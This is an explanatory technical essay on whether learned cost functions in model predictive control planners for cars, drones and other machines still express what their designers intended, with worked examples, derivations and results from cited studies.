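# Does a learned cost inside an explicit planner still mean what its designers intended?

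## Planners that minimise a cost, and four ways a cost can keep its meaning

An explicit planner is a controller that chooses its actions by solving a written optimisation problem. It predicts where each possible plan would lead, assigns each predicted future a number called its cost, and acts on the plan with the lowest cost. Engineers use such planners to run chemical plants, heat buildings, and steer legged robots, racing drones and self-driving cars. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the cost by hand and spent a long time adjusting it. Many researchers now use training instead, where an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the cost until the machine performs well. The planner still minimises a cost that anyone can inspect. But training produced the final version of that cost, which may no longer describe what the designers wanted, even if the machine does its job.

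### A car choosing a path

Picture a car in the middle lane of a motorway, closing on a slower car. It can brake and follow, or it can change lanes. The planner tries out sequences of accelerations and steering movements on a mathematical model of the car. Each sequence collects charges: for falling below the wanted speed, for straddling a lane line, for coming close to the other car, for jerking the wheel. The planner finds the sequence with the lowest total, carries out only the first fraction of a second of it, measures where the car now is, and starts again. Control engineers call this scheme model predictive control, or MPC. In a lightly simplified version of the notation of Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, the problem at each moment is

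$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; V_\theta(x_N)+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell_\theta(x_k,u_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s,\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0.$$

Here $s$ is the measured present state: the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle. The action planned for step $k$ is $u_k$, an acceleration and a rate of steering, and $x_k$ is the car's predicted state at that step. Only $x_0$ is measured. The prediction model $f$ computes each later state from the state and action before it. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. The stage cost $\ell_\theta$ is the penalty for each planned step, and the terminal cost $V_\theta$ penalises the last planned state to account for everything after it. The function $h$ collects the limits that a plan must satisfy, such as the strongest braking available, and $\theta$ is the list of numbers that training may change. We write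 $J_\theta$ for the whole sum and $u^*_\theta(s)$ for the first action of the best plan, which is the only action the car carries out.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, give a current example. Their simulated car plans one second ahead, in ten steps. For $f$ they use a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and ignores tyre forces. Apart from penalties for leaving the road or hitting another car, the stage cost is a weighted sum of squares,

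$$\ell_\theta=\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\,(z_j-\bar z_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ runs over sideways position, heading, speed, steering angle, acceleration and steering speed, $\bar z_j$ is the target for each, and $q_j$ is its weight. The weights act as prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that speed has a weight of 2 and sideways position a weight of 8. Driving 3 metres per second too slowly then costs $\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 3^2=9$ per step, and sitting one metre off the target line costs $\tfrac12\cdot 8\cdot 1^2=4$, so the planner will give up a metre of position to regain the speed. Raise the weight on position to 20 and it will stay put. The driving planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) has a similar build: it adds up terms for speed, changes of acceleration, turning and safety, and training sets the weight on each.

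A lane change adds cost immediately, through steering and crossing a line, while the regained speed reduces cost only later, perhaps after a one-second plan has ended. The terminal cost $V_\theta$ is meant to account for everything beyond the last planned step. If it did so exactly, a very short horizon would be enough, but nobody can compute the exact function for most realistic problems. Reiter and colleagues note that engineers commonly set the terminal cost to zero and rely on a longer horizon, which takes more computing.

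Even a hand-written cost may not directly represent the goal. Reiter and colleagues distinguish economic MPC, whose cost directly expresses something of interest such as time, energy or money, from tracking MPC, whose cost penalises distance from a reference path. A drone-racing team wants fast laps, but its tracking cost measures the drone's distance from a precomputed path. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) describes such costs as usually unrelated to the high-level task. So a planner's cost was often a proxy for the goal even before any training, though an engineer had chosen that proxy and could explain it.

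### The alternative: a neural policy

A neural policy maps observations straight to actions, $u=\pi_\phi(o)$, where $o$ is the sensor data and $\phi$ the network's weights. Its code contains no written prediction or cost, so any comparison of outcomes would have to happen within the weights. Tesla builds its cars this way, with one continuously trained network from sensors to controls. In a post that Teslarati reported, Tesla vice president Ashok Elluswamy argued that such a network can learn subtle value judgments from human driving, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. An explicit planner would need a written cost for the puddle and another for the oncoming lane.

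Advocates of explicit planners answer that a cost can at least be inspected. Hartmann and Naghizadeh call pure neural policies hard to verify and interpret, and argue that with a planner an engineer can trace a failure to the constraints, the cost or the targets. Amos, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues similarly wrote in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) that cost and dynamics "can be extracted and analyzed on their own". Both claims concern access to the cost. They don't establish that a person who inspects it learns anything true from it, which is harder to show.

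The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because many current systems combine the two. In the simplest arrangement, $\theta$ is a fixed list of numbers. In what Reiter and colleagues call a hierarchical architecture, a neural network takes the observations and produces a new $\theta$ for the planner at every step. Hartmann and Naghizadeh's car and Romero and colleagues' drone both work this way. The cost function then changes from step to step, so inspecting it on an empty road at noon reveals little about the cost the network will produce at a crowded junction.

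An experiment by Hartmann and Naghizadeh shows how close the two kinds of system can come. They trained neural policies as teachers, then trained students to copy the teachers' controls. Every student kept its teacher's inner layers, but some ended in an ordinary linear layer and others in an MPC planner without road or collision constraints. On scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, students of the larger teacher had a combined rate of collisions and road departures of 0.050 per vehicle with the linear layer and 0.052 with the planner. On scenes from the driving dataset nuPlan, the rates were 0.040 and 0.044. They conclude that a planner is expressive enough to replace the teacher's last layer. But the teachers contained no written cost, so the planner's weights are whatever numbers made it reproduce the teacher's controls. The student's good driving is therefore poor evidence that its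 weights express any preference.

### Three routes to a learned cost

The first way is to infer the cost from an expert's demonstrations or a judge's choices. Inverse optimal control, known in machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that demonstrated behaviour minimises an unknown cost and tries to find that cost. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to drive a real car in dense city traffic. Their system generates varied candidate trajectories, discards unsafe ones with a simple filter, scores the rest with a model learned from human driving, and follows the best. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, also learn costs for trajectories that the car could physically follow, and present the result as an "interpretable cost interface". Amos and colleagues imitated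 the expert more directly, differentiating through the planner to adjust the cost, the prediction model or both so that the planner's actions were closer to the expert's.

Inference can also work from human judgments, with no demonstration at all. Bagnell, in *AI Alignment*, a post for the self-driving company Aurora, traces the learning of rewards from preferences to early work on choosing trajectories over terrain, before developers of language models took it up. Aurora itself uses what it calls a Proposer-Ranker architecture to get the driving behaviour it wants. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, set out the mathematics for MPC. A judge sees two runs, $a$ and $b$, and picks one. The method looks for a function $\sigma_\theta$ such that

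$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\sigma_\theta(a)-\sigma_\theta(b)}}$$

fits the recorded choices. A run with a lower $\sigma_\theta$ is the likelier favourite, so the planner can use $\sigma_\theta$ directly as its cost.

The second route, reinforcement learning, needs only a reward, with no expert or judge. Romero and colleagues trained a racing drone whose network takes the drone's velocity and orientation and the corners of the next two gates, and outputs the coefficients of a quadratic cost that the planner minimises. The drone earns 10 points for passing a gate and loses 10 for a collision. Otherwise, its reward is its progress in metres towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for spinning. Training adjusts the network to increase the reward on later flights. The reward jumps at gates and crashes, and a quadratic cost has no jumps, so the planner's cost cannot be a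 copy of the reward. Instead, it becomes partly a forecast of future reward. In a simpler hovering task, Romero and colleagues found a strong correlation between the cost terms of the last planned step and the critic, a separate network that estimates future reward, so the learned terms had come to act as a terminal cost.

The third route is to search for a cost. Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, generated candidate costs for a simulated car, let the planner drive with each, and scored the driving. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES used the scores to propose better candidates, and stopped after 85. The method needs no derivatives because it uses only the cost given to the planner and the driving that results. Krupa and colleagues list Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores to pick the next candidate,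 among the other common search methods. Importantly, all of these methods score the run the car drove, whether on a road or in a simulator, rather than the run it had planned.

### Designer's cost, tuned cost and outer loss

Each of these systems involves three functions that are easily confused. The designer's cost, $C$, scores outcomes as the designers want them scored. The planner minimises the tuned cost, $J_\theta$, after training has adjusted it. The outer loss, $L(\theta)$, is the training signal used to make that adjustment. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, had already distinguished a designer's objective reward from an agent's internal reward and argued for letting them differ.

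| System | Tuned cost | Outer loss | Designer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, Jain and colleagues | Fixed weights on speed, collisions, road and lanes | Designer's cost, added up over driven runs | Written down, with the same features and different weights |
| Racing drone, Romero and colleagues | Quadratic coefficients, new at every step | The reward with its sign reversed | Fast laps without crashes, which the reward approximates |
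| Simulated car, Hartmann and Naghizadeh | Weights and targets, new at every step | Squared difference from the teacher's controls | Reach the goals, hit nothing, stay on the road |
| Linked masses, Krupa and colleagues | Fixed quadratic weights | Poor predictions of the judge's choices | Written down, because a known formula played the judge |

The simulated car of Jain and colleagues is the cleanest case, since its designer's cost is available in full. Their outer loss is

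$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C\big(x_t,\,u^*_\theta(x_t)\big)\right],$$

the designer's cost summed over the states that the car really visits, and averaged over starting conditions. In their first scenario $T$ is 15 steps, while the planner looks ahead only 5. The formula contains $\theta$ in just one place, inside the action. Two tuned costs that lead to the same driving get the same score, however different they are as functions, and no term anywhere compares $J_\theta$ with $C$. An imitation loss has this property too, with an expert's controls in place of the designer's cost.

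Reiter and colleagues draw a related distinction between aligned and closed-loop learning. In aligned learning, each part of the planner has its own objective. The prediction model must fit observed motion, and the terminal cost must approximate the true cost beyond the planning horizon. In closed-loop learning, training may change any part in whatever way improves performance. They judge that "explainability, safety, generalization, and adaptability get lost" as a result, particularly when the model or the constraints may change as well. This is a survey's general assessment, supported by no measurements, but one would expect it when the loss depends only on how well the system drives.

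### Four senses in which a cost keeps its meaning

A tuned cost $J_\theta$ can keep the meaning its designers intended in four ways. It is *operative* if the planner minimises it when choosing actions. It is *faithful* if it ranks outcomes as the designer's cost $C$ does, meaning that for any two completed runs $a$ and $b$, $J_\theta(a)<J_\theta(b)$ exactly when $C(a)<C(b)$. Only the order matters, so doubling the cost of every run leaves it faithful. It is *transferable* if it still yields the intended behaviour when the prediction model, the horizon or the surroundings change. It is *readable* if a person can correctly predict the planner's behaviour from it.

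An invented delivery van shows that a cost can keep its meaning in one of these ways but not in others. The van should keep one metre from the kerb, so the designer's cost is $C=(d-1)^2$, where $d$ is its distance from the kerb in metres. The road slopes towards the kerb, but the prediction model doesn't include the slope, so the van settles 0.2 metres too close to the kerb. Training compensates by moving the target, so the tuned cost is $(d-1.2)^2$ and the van now drives at exactly one metre. The tuned cost is operative, because the planner minimises it at every step. It is not faithful, because it gives a run at 1.2 metres a score of 0 and a run at 1.0 metres a score of 0.04, while the designer's cost ranks those two runs in the opposite order. It is also not transferable, because on a level road the van would drive at 1.2 metres.

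Now suppose the road is level and a typing error sets the target to 0.3 metres. The cost $(d-0.3)^2$ is readable, because anyone who reads it will correctly predict that the van hugs the kerb, but it is unfaithful. Conversely, a neural network with a million weights might return exactly $(d-1)^2$ for every input. It would be faithful, but a person would learn nothing from studying its weights.

A cost can transfer without being faithful. Suppose the tuned cost triples the penalty for errors on the kerb side, to $3(d-1)^2$ when $d<1$, and leaves it unchanged on the other side. With an accurate model and a clear road, the van still drives at one metre, whatever its horizon. But the tuned cost is lower at 1.3 metres (0.09) than at 0.8 metres (0.12), while the designer's cost is lower at 0.8 (0.04) than at 1.3 (0.09). Nobody would notice the difference until a parked car blocked the one-metre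 line and left only those two gaps. Transferability therefore always holds over some range of changes, and a claim of it means little unless the range is stated.

A faithful cost can also fail to transfer. For example, the designer's cost, with a penalty for delay added, might be copied unchanged into the planner of a van that is behind a stopped lorry. With a horizon of ten seconds, the van pulls out and passes. If the horizon is cut to one second, the planner counts the cost of pulling out but not the time saved, so the van waits behind the lorry indefinitely, even though every ranking in the cost is right.

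Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Krupa and colleagues tested this by simulating three masses joined by springs, with a known quadratic cost in place of a human judge. They checked how often each learned cost ranked new pairs of runs as the known cost did. A cost with random weights agreed on 82.6% of pairs, but a planner that minimised it performed 83% worse than one using the known cost. A cost learned from 60 comparisons agreed on 94.8% and performed 11% worse, while one learned from 100 agreed on 95.0% and performed 23% worse. The worse performance with 100 comparisons may be chance, but there is also a plausible explanation. The test pairs were ordinary runs, whereas a planner searches for the run with the lowest cost, and a few wrong rankings at that extreme can matter more than many elsewhere. With 1,000 comparisons, agreement reached 99.8% and the planner performed about 1%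 worse.

### Why the operative sense comes almost free, and buys little

An explicit planner minimises its cost by construction, because the action it chooses, $u^*_\theta(s)$, is always the first step of the plan that minimises $J_\theta$. The claim that a neural policy minimises a particular cost is instead a hypothesis about its behaviour, which evidence could refute.

A planner's action minimises its cost only if the solver succeeds. When the cost or the motion of the machine is not convex, which roughly means that a plan can beat all similar plans without being the best overall, Reiter and colleagues consider finding the global minimum intractable in general. Hartmann and Naghizadeh's solver runs five rounds of approximation, and the system then acts on the result. Jain and colleagues take 100 gradient steps from each of three starting plans (go straight, steer left, steer right) and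 keep the best result. In one of their scenarios, with a single starting plan, the car stayed in its lane because the search never found the better option of slowing down and merging behind a neighbouring car. Amos and colleagues report that their solver sometimes stops before it has converged. A system that scores a finite set of candidates, like that of Phan-Minh and colleagues, finds the best of those that survived its filter and does not evaluate trajectories it never proposed. In all these cases the cost still guides the search, but the action is only the best one found. This also reduces readability, because a person who works out the lowest-cost plan will predict something that the machine does not do.

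Suppose, though, that the solver is perfect. It still does not follow that the cost is faithful, transferable or readable, and a simple construction shows why. Take any policy $\pi$ whatever, good or terrible, and give the planner the cost

$$J(u_0;s)=\lVert u_0-\pi(s)\rVert^2 .$$

The planner minimises this cost by copying $\pi$. The cost is fully operative, but it contains information only about which action $\pi$ would take, and none about outcomes. Jain and colleagues use the same construction, with the ideal controls in place of $\pi$, to prove that a cost leading the planner to the best behaviour always exists. They set it aside as impractical because writing it down requires already knowing the ideal controls. A network that produces new targets at every step could do something similar. In Hartmann and Naghizadeh's car, the network sets a target sideways position, heading, speed and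 steering angle for each tenth of a second, and the planner follows these targets as well as it can. Failure rates cannot show how much of the good driving comes from the targets and how much from the trade-offs that the weights express.

The trouble can also arise with an uncontrived cost and without a large network. The tuned cost of Jain and colleagues is a short list of weights on features with plain names. In their first scenario, the car comes up behind a slower one in the centre lane of a highway, and the designer's cost does not favour any lane. The search returned a tuned cost that penalises the car for staying in the centre of its lane. Driving with this tuned cost made the designer's cost of the run 86% lower than when the planner minimised the designer's cost directly.

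## How training changes a cost through the planner

Jain and colleagues found their lane-centre penalty by trial and error. That is practical for a handful of weights, but the network that sets the cost for Romero and colleagues' drone has more than a quarter of a million. Training that many weights requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each one would alter the outer loss.

The planner makes this gradient hard to compute. Software can differentiate a neural network one formula at a time because the network is a chain of formulas. But a planner finds its action by searching, and there is usually no formula that gives the action as a function of the cost.

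### Differentiating a minimum

Take an invented cart that stands at position 0 on a track. Its planner looks one step ahead, predicts that a push of size $u$ moves the cart $u$ metres, and minimises

$$J=\tfrac12\,q\,(u-m)^2+\tfrac12\,u^2 .$$

The target position is $m$, the weight on reaching it is $q$, and the second term charges for effort. At the minimum the slope of the cost is zero:

$$q\,(u^*-m)+u^*=0 .$$

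With $q=1$ and $m=2$, the cart moves 1 metre. Suppose that an expert moves it 1.5 metres, and that the outer loss is $L=\tfrac12(u^*-1.5)^2$.

If $q$ rises slightly, $u^*$ must shift so that the slope is still zero. Differentiating the whole equation with respect to $q$ gives

$$(u^*-m)+(q+1)\frac{du^*}{dq}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{du^*}{dq}=\frac{m-u^*}{q+1}=\frac12 .$$

This is implicit differentiation, which gives the derivative of $u^*$ without solving the equation for $u^*$. The same step for the target gives $du^*/dm=q/(q+1)=\tfrac12$. The cart stops half a metre short of the expert, so by the chain rule the slope of $L$ is $-\tfrac14$ with respect to both the weight and the target, and training raises both.

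Raising the weight alone to 3, or moving the target alone to 3 metres, would reproduce the expert exactly. Gradient descent in small steps on both ends near a weight of 1.45 and a target of 2.54 metres. If the designers wanted the cart at 2 metres, the tuned cost now has the wrong target even though the outer loss is zero.

### One more planning problem

A real plan has many steps, and each predicted state must follow from the one before. Write $z$ for all the planned states and actions together, and $c(z;\theta)=0$ for the requirement that they obey the prediction model. The slope of the cost need not be zero at the best plan, because the model may rule out every cheaper one. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions take the place of the zero slope:

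$$\nabla_z J_\theta(z)+\Big(\frac{\partial c}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda=0,\qquad c(z;\theta)=0 .$$

Each number in $\lambda$ is a multiplier, the price of one constraint: it measures how fast the lowest achievable cost would change if that constraint shifted a little. Limits such as the strongest braking available bring multipliers of their own. Now collect the plan and the multipliers in $w=(z,\lambda)$ and write all the conditions as $G(w;\theta)=0$. Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU*, give the general result:

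$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial\theta}=-M^{-1}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta},\qquad M=\frac{\partial G}{\partial w}.$$

For the cart, $M$ was the single number $q+1$. The formula holds only where $M$ has an inverse.

Working out $\partial w/\partial\theta$ in full would be wasteful, since training needs only its effect on the one number $L$. The shortcut comes from the founding study of the field, *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*. Suppose that the motion is linear, $x_{k+1}=A_k\tau_k+b_k$, where $\tau_k=(x_k,u_k)$, and that each step costs $\tfrac12\tau_k^\top C_k\tau_k+c_k^\top\tau_k$. Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, and a quick backward recursion solves it. Amos and colleagues showed that the gradient comes from solving one more problem of the same kind:

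$$\min_{d}\;\sum_k \tfrac12\,d_k^\top C_k\,d_k+\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tau_k}\Big)^{\!\top}d_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{x_0}=0,\quad d_{x_{k+1}}=A_k d_k .$$

The slopes of the outer loss replace the linear cost terms $c_k$, and the constants $b_k$ drop out. The solution $d$ is a change of plan that the model allows and that would reduce the outer loss. The gradients follow at once:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}=d_k,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_k}=\tfrac12\big(d_k\tau_k^\top+\tau_k d_k^\top\big).$$

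For the cart, the extra problem is to minimise $\tfrac12\cdot2\,d^2-\tfrac12 d$, which gives $d=\tfrac14$, a step towards the expert. The second solve can reuse the matrix factorisations of the first, so it adds almost no computing time.

Cars and drones move nonlinearly, so their solvers approximate the motion as linear and the cost as quadratic around the current plan, solve that easier problem, and repeat until the plan stops changing. Amos and colleagues differentiate only the last approximation. If an action is at its limit, they set its entry in $d$ to zero. A car that is braking as hard as it can would brake just as hard under a slightly different cost, so that action provides no information for training the cost.

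### Unfinished solvers, sudden jumps and other routes

All of this assumes that the solver has finished. Amos and colleagues warn that the gradient is usually wrong when the solver stops early or has no stable answer to reach, as often happens when the prediction model is a neural network. The alternative is unrolling, which treats each round of the solver as a network layer and differentiates through all of them. Unrolling works with an unfinished solver, but its backward pass takes longer with every round. Buo, Cammarota and colleagues also call it numerically unstable in *CA-AC-MPC* (2026).

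The two methods can also lead to different costs. Implicit differentiation measures how the exact minimum would move if the cost changed, so it can treat the solver as a black box, as *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (Look, Doneva and colleagues, 2020) points out. Unrolling measures how the output that a particular solver reaches after a fixed number of rounds would move. One would therefore expect a cost trained by unrolling to include corrections for that solver's errors.

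Even with a perfect solver, the gradient can jump when a plan reaches or leaves a limit, which can disrupt training. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a planner that pushes a point mass towards a position it cannot reach with the acceleration allowed. They trained a single weight, using an outer loss chosen to balance accuracy and effort differently from the planner's cost. Gradient descent stalled from starting weights of both 0.1 and 10. When they replaced the hard limits with a smooth penalty that rises steeply near them, it reached 1.10 from both starts. Without such smoothing, a weight's final value may reflect only where gradient descent got stuck.

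Gradient-free search avoids both difficulties but needs many more trials. Some recent methods fall between gradient-free search and differentiating the planner. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) plans and learns by evaluating the cost, without differentiating the planner, so it can handle a cost with sudden jumps. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) avoids solving the planning problem during training. It runs recorded actions through the prediction model, adds up the predicted cost, and adjusts the model, the stage cost and the terminal cost together.

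### What the outer loss leaves out

Zhang and colleagues' derivation assumes that the outer loss depends on $\theta$ only through the plan. Look and colleagues give the more general form, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial u^*}\,\frac{du^*}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

Training learns from behaviour only through the first term. That term becomes zero once no small change in the cost would improve the behaviour, even if $J_\theta$ has drifted far from the designer's cost $C$. The second term covers any direct dependence of the loss on the parameters, and Look and colleagues note that engineers can use it as a regulariser, a penalty on the parameters themselves. If $J_\theta$ and $C$ share the same features, that penalty could be the distance between their weights. The usual outer losses contain no such penalty, so nothing keeps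 $J_\theta$ close to $C$, even when training starts from $C$.

In *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, East, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) compared a learned cost with the true one throughout training. Their simulated expert controlled a line of ten vehicles, aiming for 30-metre gaps and never allowing one below 10 metres. The learner was given the correct prediction model and learned the weights on spacing errors, relative speed and acceleration by imitating the expert's planned controls. Every learned controller kept the vehicles safely apart and settled at the right spacing, but the weights generally did not converge to the expert's. East and colleagues explain that the same plan can minimise the cost under many sets of weights, so a growing error in the weights need not mean that the learned cost is "incorrect".

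That defence is right about the controls they tested, and some of the error may also be harmless scaling. But they did not separate scaling from real differences in the trade-offs, so we cannot tell from the result whether the learned costs were faithful.

### What the 2018 experiments recovered

Amos and colleagues claim that people can extract and analyse the cost and the prediction model separately. This would matter most if training reliably found the true cost and model. Their linear experiment tested this only for the prediction model, because the learner already had the expert's cost. Expert and learner were both LQR planners with three state variables, three controls and a horizon of five steps, and the learner had to discover the dynamics by matching the expert's planned controls. In four of eight runs it recovered the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly. The other four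 got stuck in local minima of the imitation loss, with dynamics far from the true ones. Imperfect imitation at least made those failures visible, whereas the cart with the misplaced target shows no such sign.

They did learn costs in two standard simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole hinged on top. The cost was a weighted squared distance from a goal state,

$$C(\tau)=\lVert w_g\circ(\tau-\tau_g)\rVert^2 ,$$

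where $\tau_g$ is the goal, $w_g$ holds one weight for each state variable and control, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Some runs learned this cost with the physics given. Others learned the physics (masses, lengths and gravity) with the cost given, and a third group learned both. Adjusting the weights and the goal together proved unstable, so training alternated between them every ten passes through the data. The invented cart suggests one possible reason: a stronger weight and a more distant target can have the same effect on the controls.

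In nearly every case, the learned planners imitated the expert much better than a neural network trained on the same data. The paper also reports recovering the true cost and dynamics "in many cases", but it gives no count. For these tasks it plots imitation losses, which measure agreement between controls, not the distance between the learned cost and the expert's. Recovery was also made easier because the expert was itself a planner whose cost and physics had the same form as the learner's, so the learner could represent both. A human driver may not be minimising any cost of the form that engineers choose.

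In a final experiment, Amos and colleagues gave the expert's pendulum extra damping and a wind-like force, neither of which the learner's model could represent. They kept the cost fixed and fitted the remaining physics in two ways. Conventional system identification, which fits a model to observed motion, predicted the next state slightly better, but training on the imitation loss produced the better imitator. They argue that the task should guide the fitting because engineers rarely want an accurate model for its own sake. That is a sensible argument if the goal is performance, but it weakens the case for analysing the parts separately. The mass and length in the model trained on the imitation loss are fitted to reproduce the expert's controls, so they need not be the best physical estimates.

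### Reward as a set of policy parameters

Training a planner's objective by gradient predates differentiable MPC. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis observed that a planning algorithm turns a reward into behaviour, so the reward's parameters can be treated as the parameters of a policy. Their algorithm, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), adjusts an agent's internal reward to increase the objective reward that its designer receives.

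At each step the agent looks $d$ actions ahead with its model and computes a score $Q_d(o,a)$ for every action $a$ available after observation $o$. It then chooses at random, favouring high scores, so that a small change in the reward changes the probabilities smoothly. The gradient of the scores obeys

$$\nabla_\theta Q_d(o,a)=\nabla_\theta R_\theta(o,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\,\nabla_\theta Q_{d-1}(o',b^*),$$

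where $R_\theta$ is the internal reward, $T$ gives the model's probability of each next observation $o'$, $\gamma$ discounts later steps, and $b^*$ is the best next action. This is the ordinary planning recursion with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward. As with the extra LQR solve, differentiating the planner takes a second round of planning. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,(r_{t+1}z_{t+1}-\lambda\theta_t).$$

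Here $r_{t+1}$ is the designer's reward and $z_{t+1}$ is a fading record of which parameter changes would have made recent actions more likely. After a good reward, the update adjusts the internal reward's parameters to make those actions more likely.

The final term, in which $\lambda$ is now a penalty strength, pulls the parameters towards zero to keep them bounded. It doesn't hold them close to what the designer intended. In the experiments, Sorg and colleagues set this term to zero and capped the parameters instead.

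One experiment placed a simulated bird in a small grid with three corridors, where a worm appeared at the end of one corridor at a time. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten, and the bird's internal reward began as a copy of it. Food was never more than six steps away, and a bird that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from changes to its internal reward. Birds with shorter horizons ate more worms after PGRD changed their internal reward. When that reward had a separate value for every pair of observation and action, they ate at close to the best possible rate at every planning depth tested. In a second task, which used a two-link robot arm and a perfect model, a tuned reward again outperformed the designer's reward when the planner could look only a few steps ahead.

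Sorg and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently detailed reward can make a planner reproduce any policy, however wrong its model. They build this reward by choosing a score for each action and subtracting the future value that the faulty model will predict. Planning adds that value back, which leaves the chosen scores. A planner can therefore behave well after training even if its internal reward is mostly a correction for the model's errors.

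In *Reinforcement Planning*, published the same year, Zucker and Bagnell (2010) developed a related method for shortest-path planners and applied it to a simulated marble maze. They too started from the fact that such a planner uses a simplified model of the world.

### A drone that receives a new cost at every step

Actor-critic MPC combines reinforcement learning with differentiation through a planner. Romero and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to estimate from sampled flights which actions should become more likely. Implicit differentiation carries that signal back through the planner to the coefficients of its cost, and ordinary backpropagation carries it on to the network that produced those coefficients.

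For each planned step the network outputs a quadratic and a linear coefficient for every state variable and control. Completing the square shows what these amount to:

$$Qx^2+px=Q\Big(x+\frac{p}{2Q}\Big)^2-\frac{p^2}{4Q}.$$

The network is thus setting a weight $Q$ and a target $-p/2Q$, the pair that the invented cart could trade against each other.

Romero and colleagues used a detailed simulator to compare this drone with one flown by a neural network alone and one flown by a conventional planner tracking a precomputed path. The starting positions varied more widely than in training, and in one test a gust pushed the drone with a force of one and a half times its weight. None of the training had included wind. The share of successful flights was as follows.

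| Controller | Horizontal course | Vertical course | Vertical course with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 74.8% | 53.6% | 6.5% |
| Path-tracking planner | 64.9% | 72.3% | 0% |
| Planner with learned cost | 90.4% | 64.5% | 83.3% |

The tracking planner did best on the calm vertical course partly by flying at less than half the speed, since it mostly let the drone fall. On a real racing track, the learned planner and the network alone performed almost equally, with lap times of 5.40 and 5.39 seconds and success rates of 87.5% and 85.7%, respectively. Training the planner took 11.5 hours, while training the network took 21 minutes.

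The wind result is evidence that the learned cost can transfer to one kind of disturbance. We can infer little from it about faithfulness, because the planner also contains a model of the drone's motion, and Romero and colleagues credit much of the robustness to that model.

Romero and colleagues' evidence about what the cost means is a link between the hovering drone's last-step cost and the critic. To test for this link, they used a quadratic reward and a two-step horizon, recorded the critic's slopes and curvatures at 524,288 points, and trained a single linear layer to predict the cost coefficients from them. The layer succeeded, while the same procedure failed on random data. They conclude that the critic has learned about the shape of the cost landscape that the planner uses.

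The random-data check makes overfitting an unlikely explanation, but both sets of numbers could still vary with the drone's state in related ways. Even a perfect match would show only that the cost is related to another learned network, not that it reflects what a person wanted. The analysis also covered only hovering, so the costs used in racing remain unexplained.

### Faster training and wider use

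Much of the work since 2025 has tried to reduce computing time. Buo and colleagues kept the drone's architecture and rewrote the solver to run on graphics processors, which made it ten to a hundred times faster in simulation. They say such policies keep the interpretability of MPC, but a faster solver doesn't make a constantly changing cost easier to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm. PPO reuses the same data several times and must solve the planning problem again each time. Their method differentiates through the simulated drive and uses each solution for a single update. On a racing task it trained on 3.3 million steps in seven minutes, 46 times faster than PPO with a planner, and earned a higher reward. They then tested a learned planner in a full-size Lexus on a closed course with a puddle at a corner. It completed all four trials, which included 12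 passes through the puddle, while the conventional planner approached at a similar speed and spun out in all four. The car drove better on that corner with the learned cost, but the trials don't show whether that cost penalises sliding or just happens to favour a safer line.

Other groups have applied the method in new settings. In *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a network sets the cost parameters to suit the context, and training compares the resulting plan with a reference plan. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes home heating and cooling controllers. An earlier controller, Gnu-RL, learned how the building responds, but an engineer set its cost. The newer Ibex-RL learns both, first by imitation and then during operation, so its cost can keep changing after installation.

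*Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) studies a drone that carries a swinging load, using a prediction model that cannot represent all of the load's momentum. With this model, a conventional planner tips the drone over. Training a critic as part of the planner's cost prevents this by favouring a slower approach. Training also shifts the critic's lowest point away from that of the hand-written stage cost to allow for the missing momentum, so the critic's lowest point no longer marks the position the designers preferred.

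## Why the same behaviour fits many different costs

The drone's critic shifted to make up for a flaw in the prediction model, but East and colleagues found that a learned cost can differ from the intended one even when the prediction model is correct. The problem lies in inferring a cost from behaviour. It is easiest to see in the best possible case, where the demonstrator plans perfectly and the learner knows the demonstrator's planner and prediction model and can watch for as long as it likes. Real demonstrators make the problem harder because how they plan is unknown.

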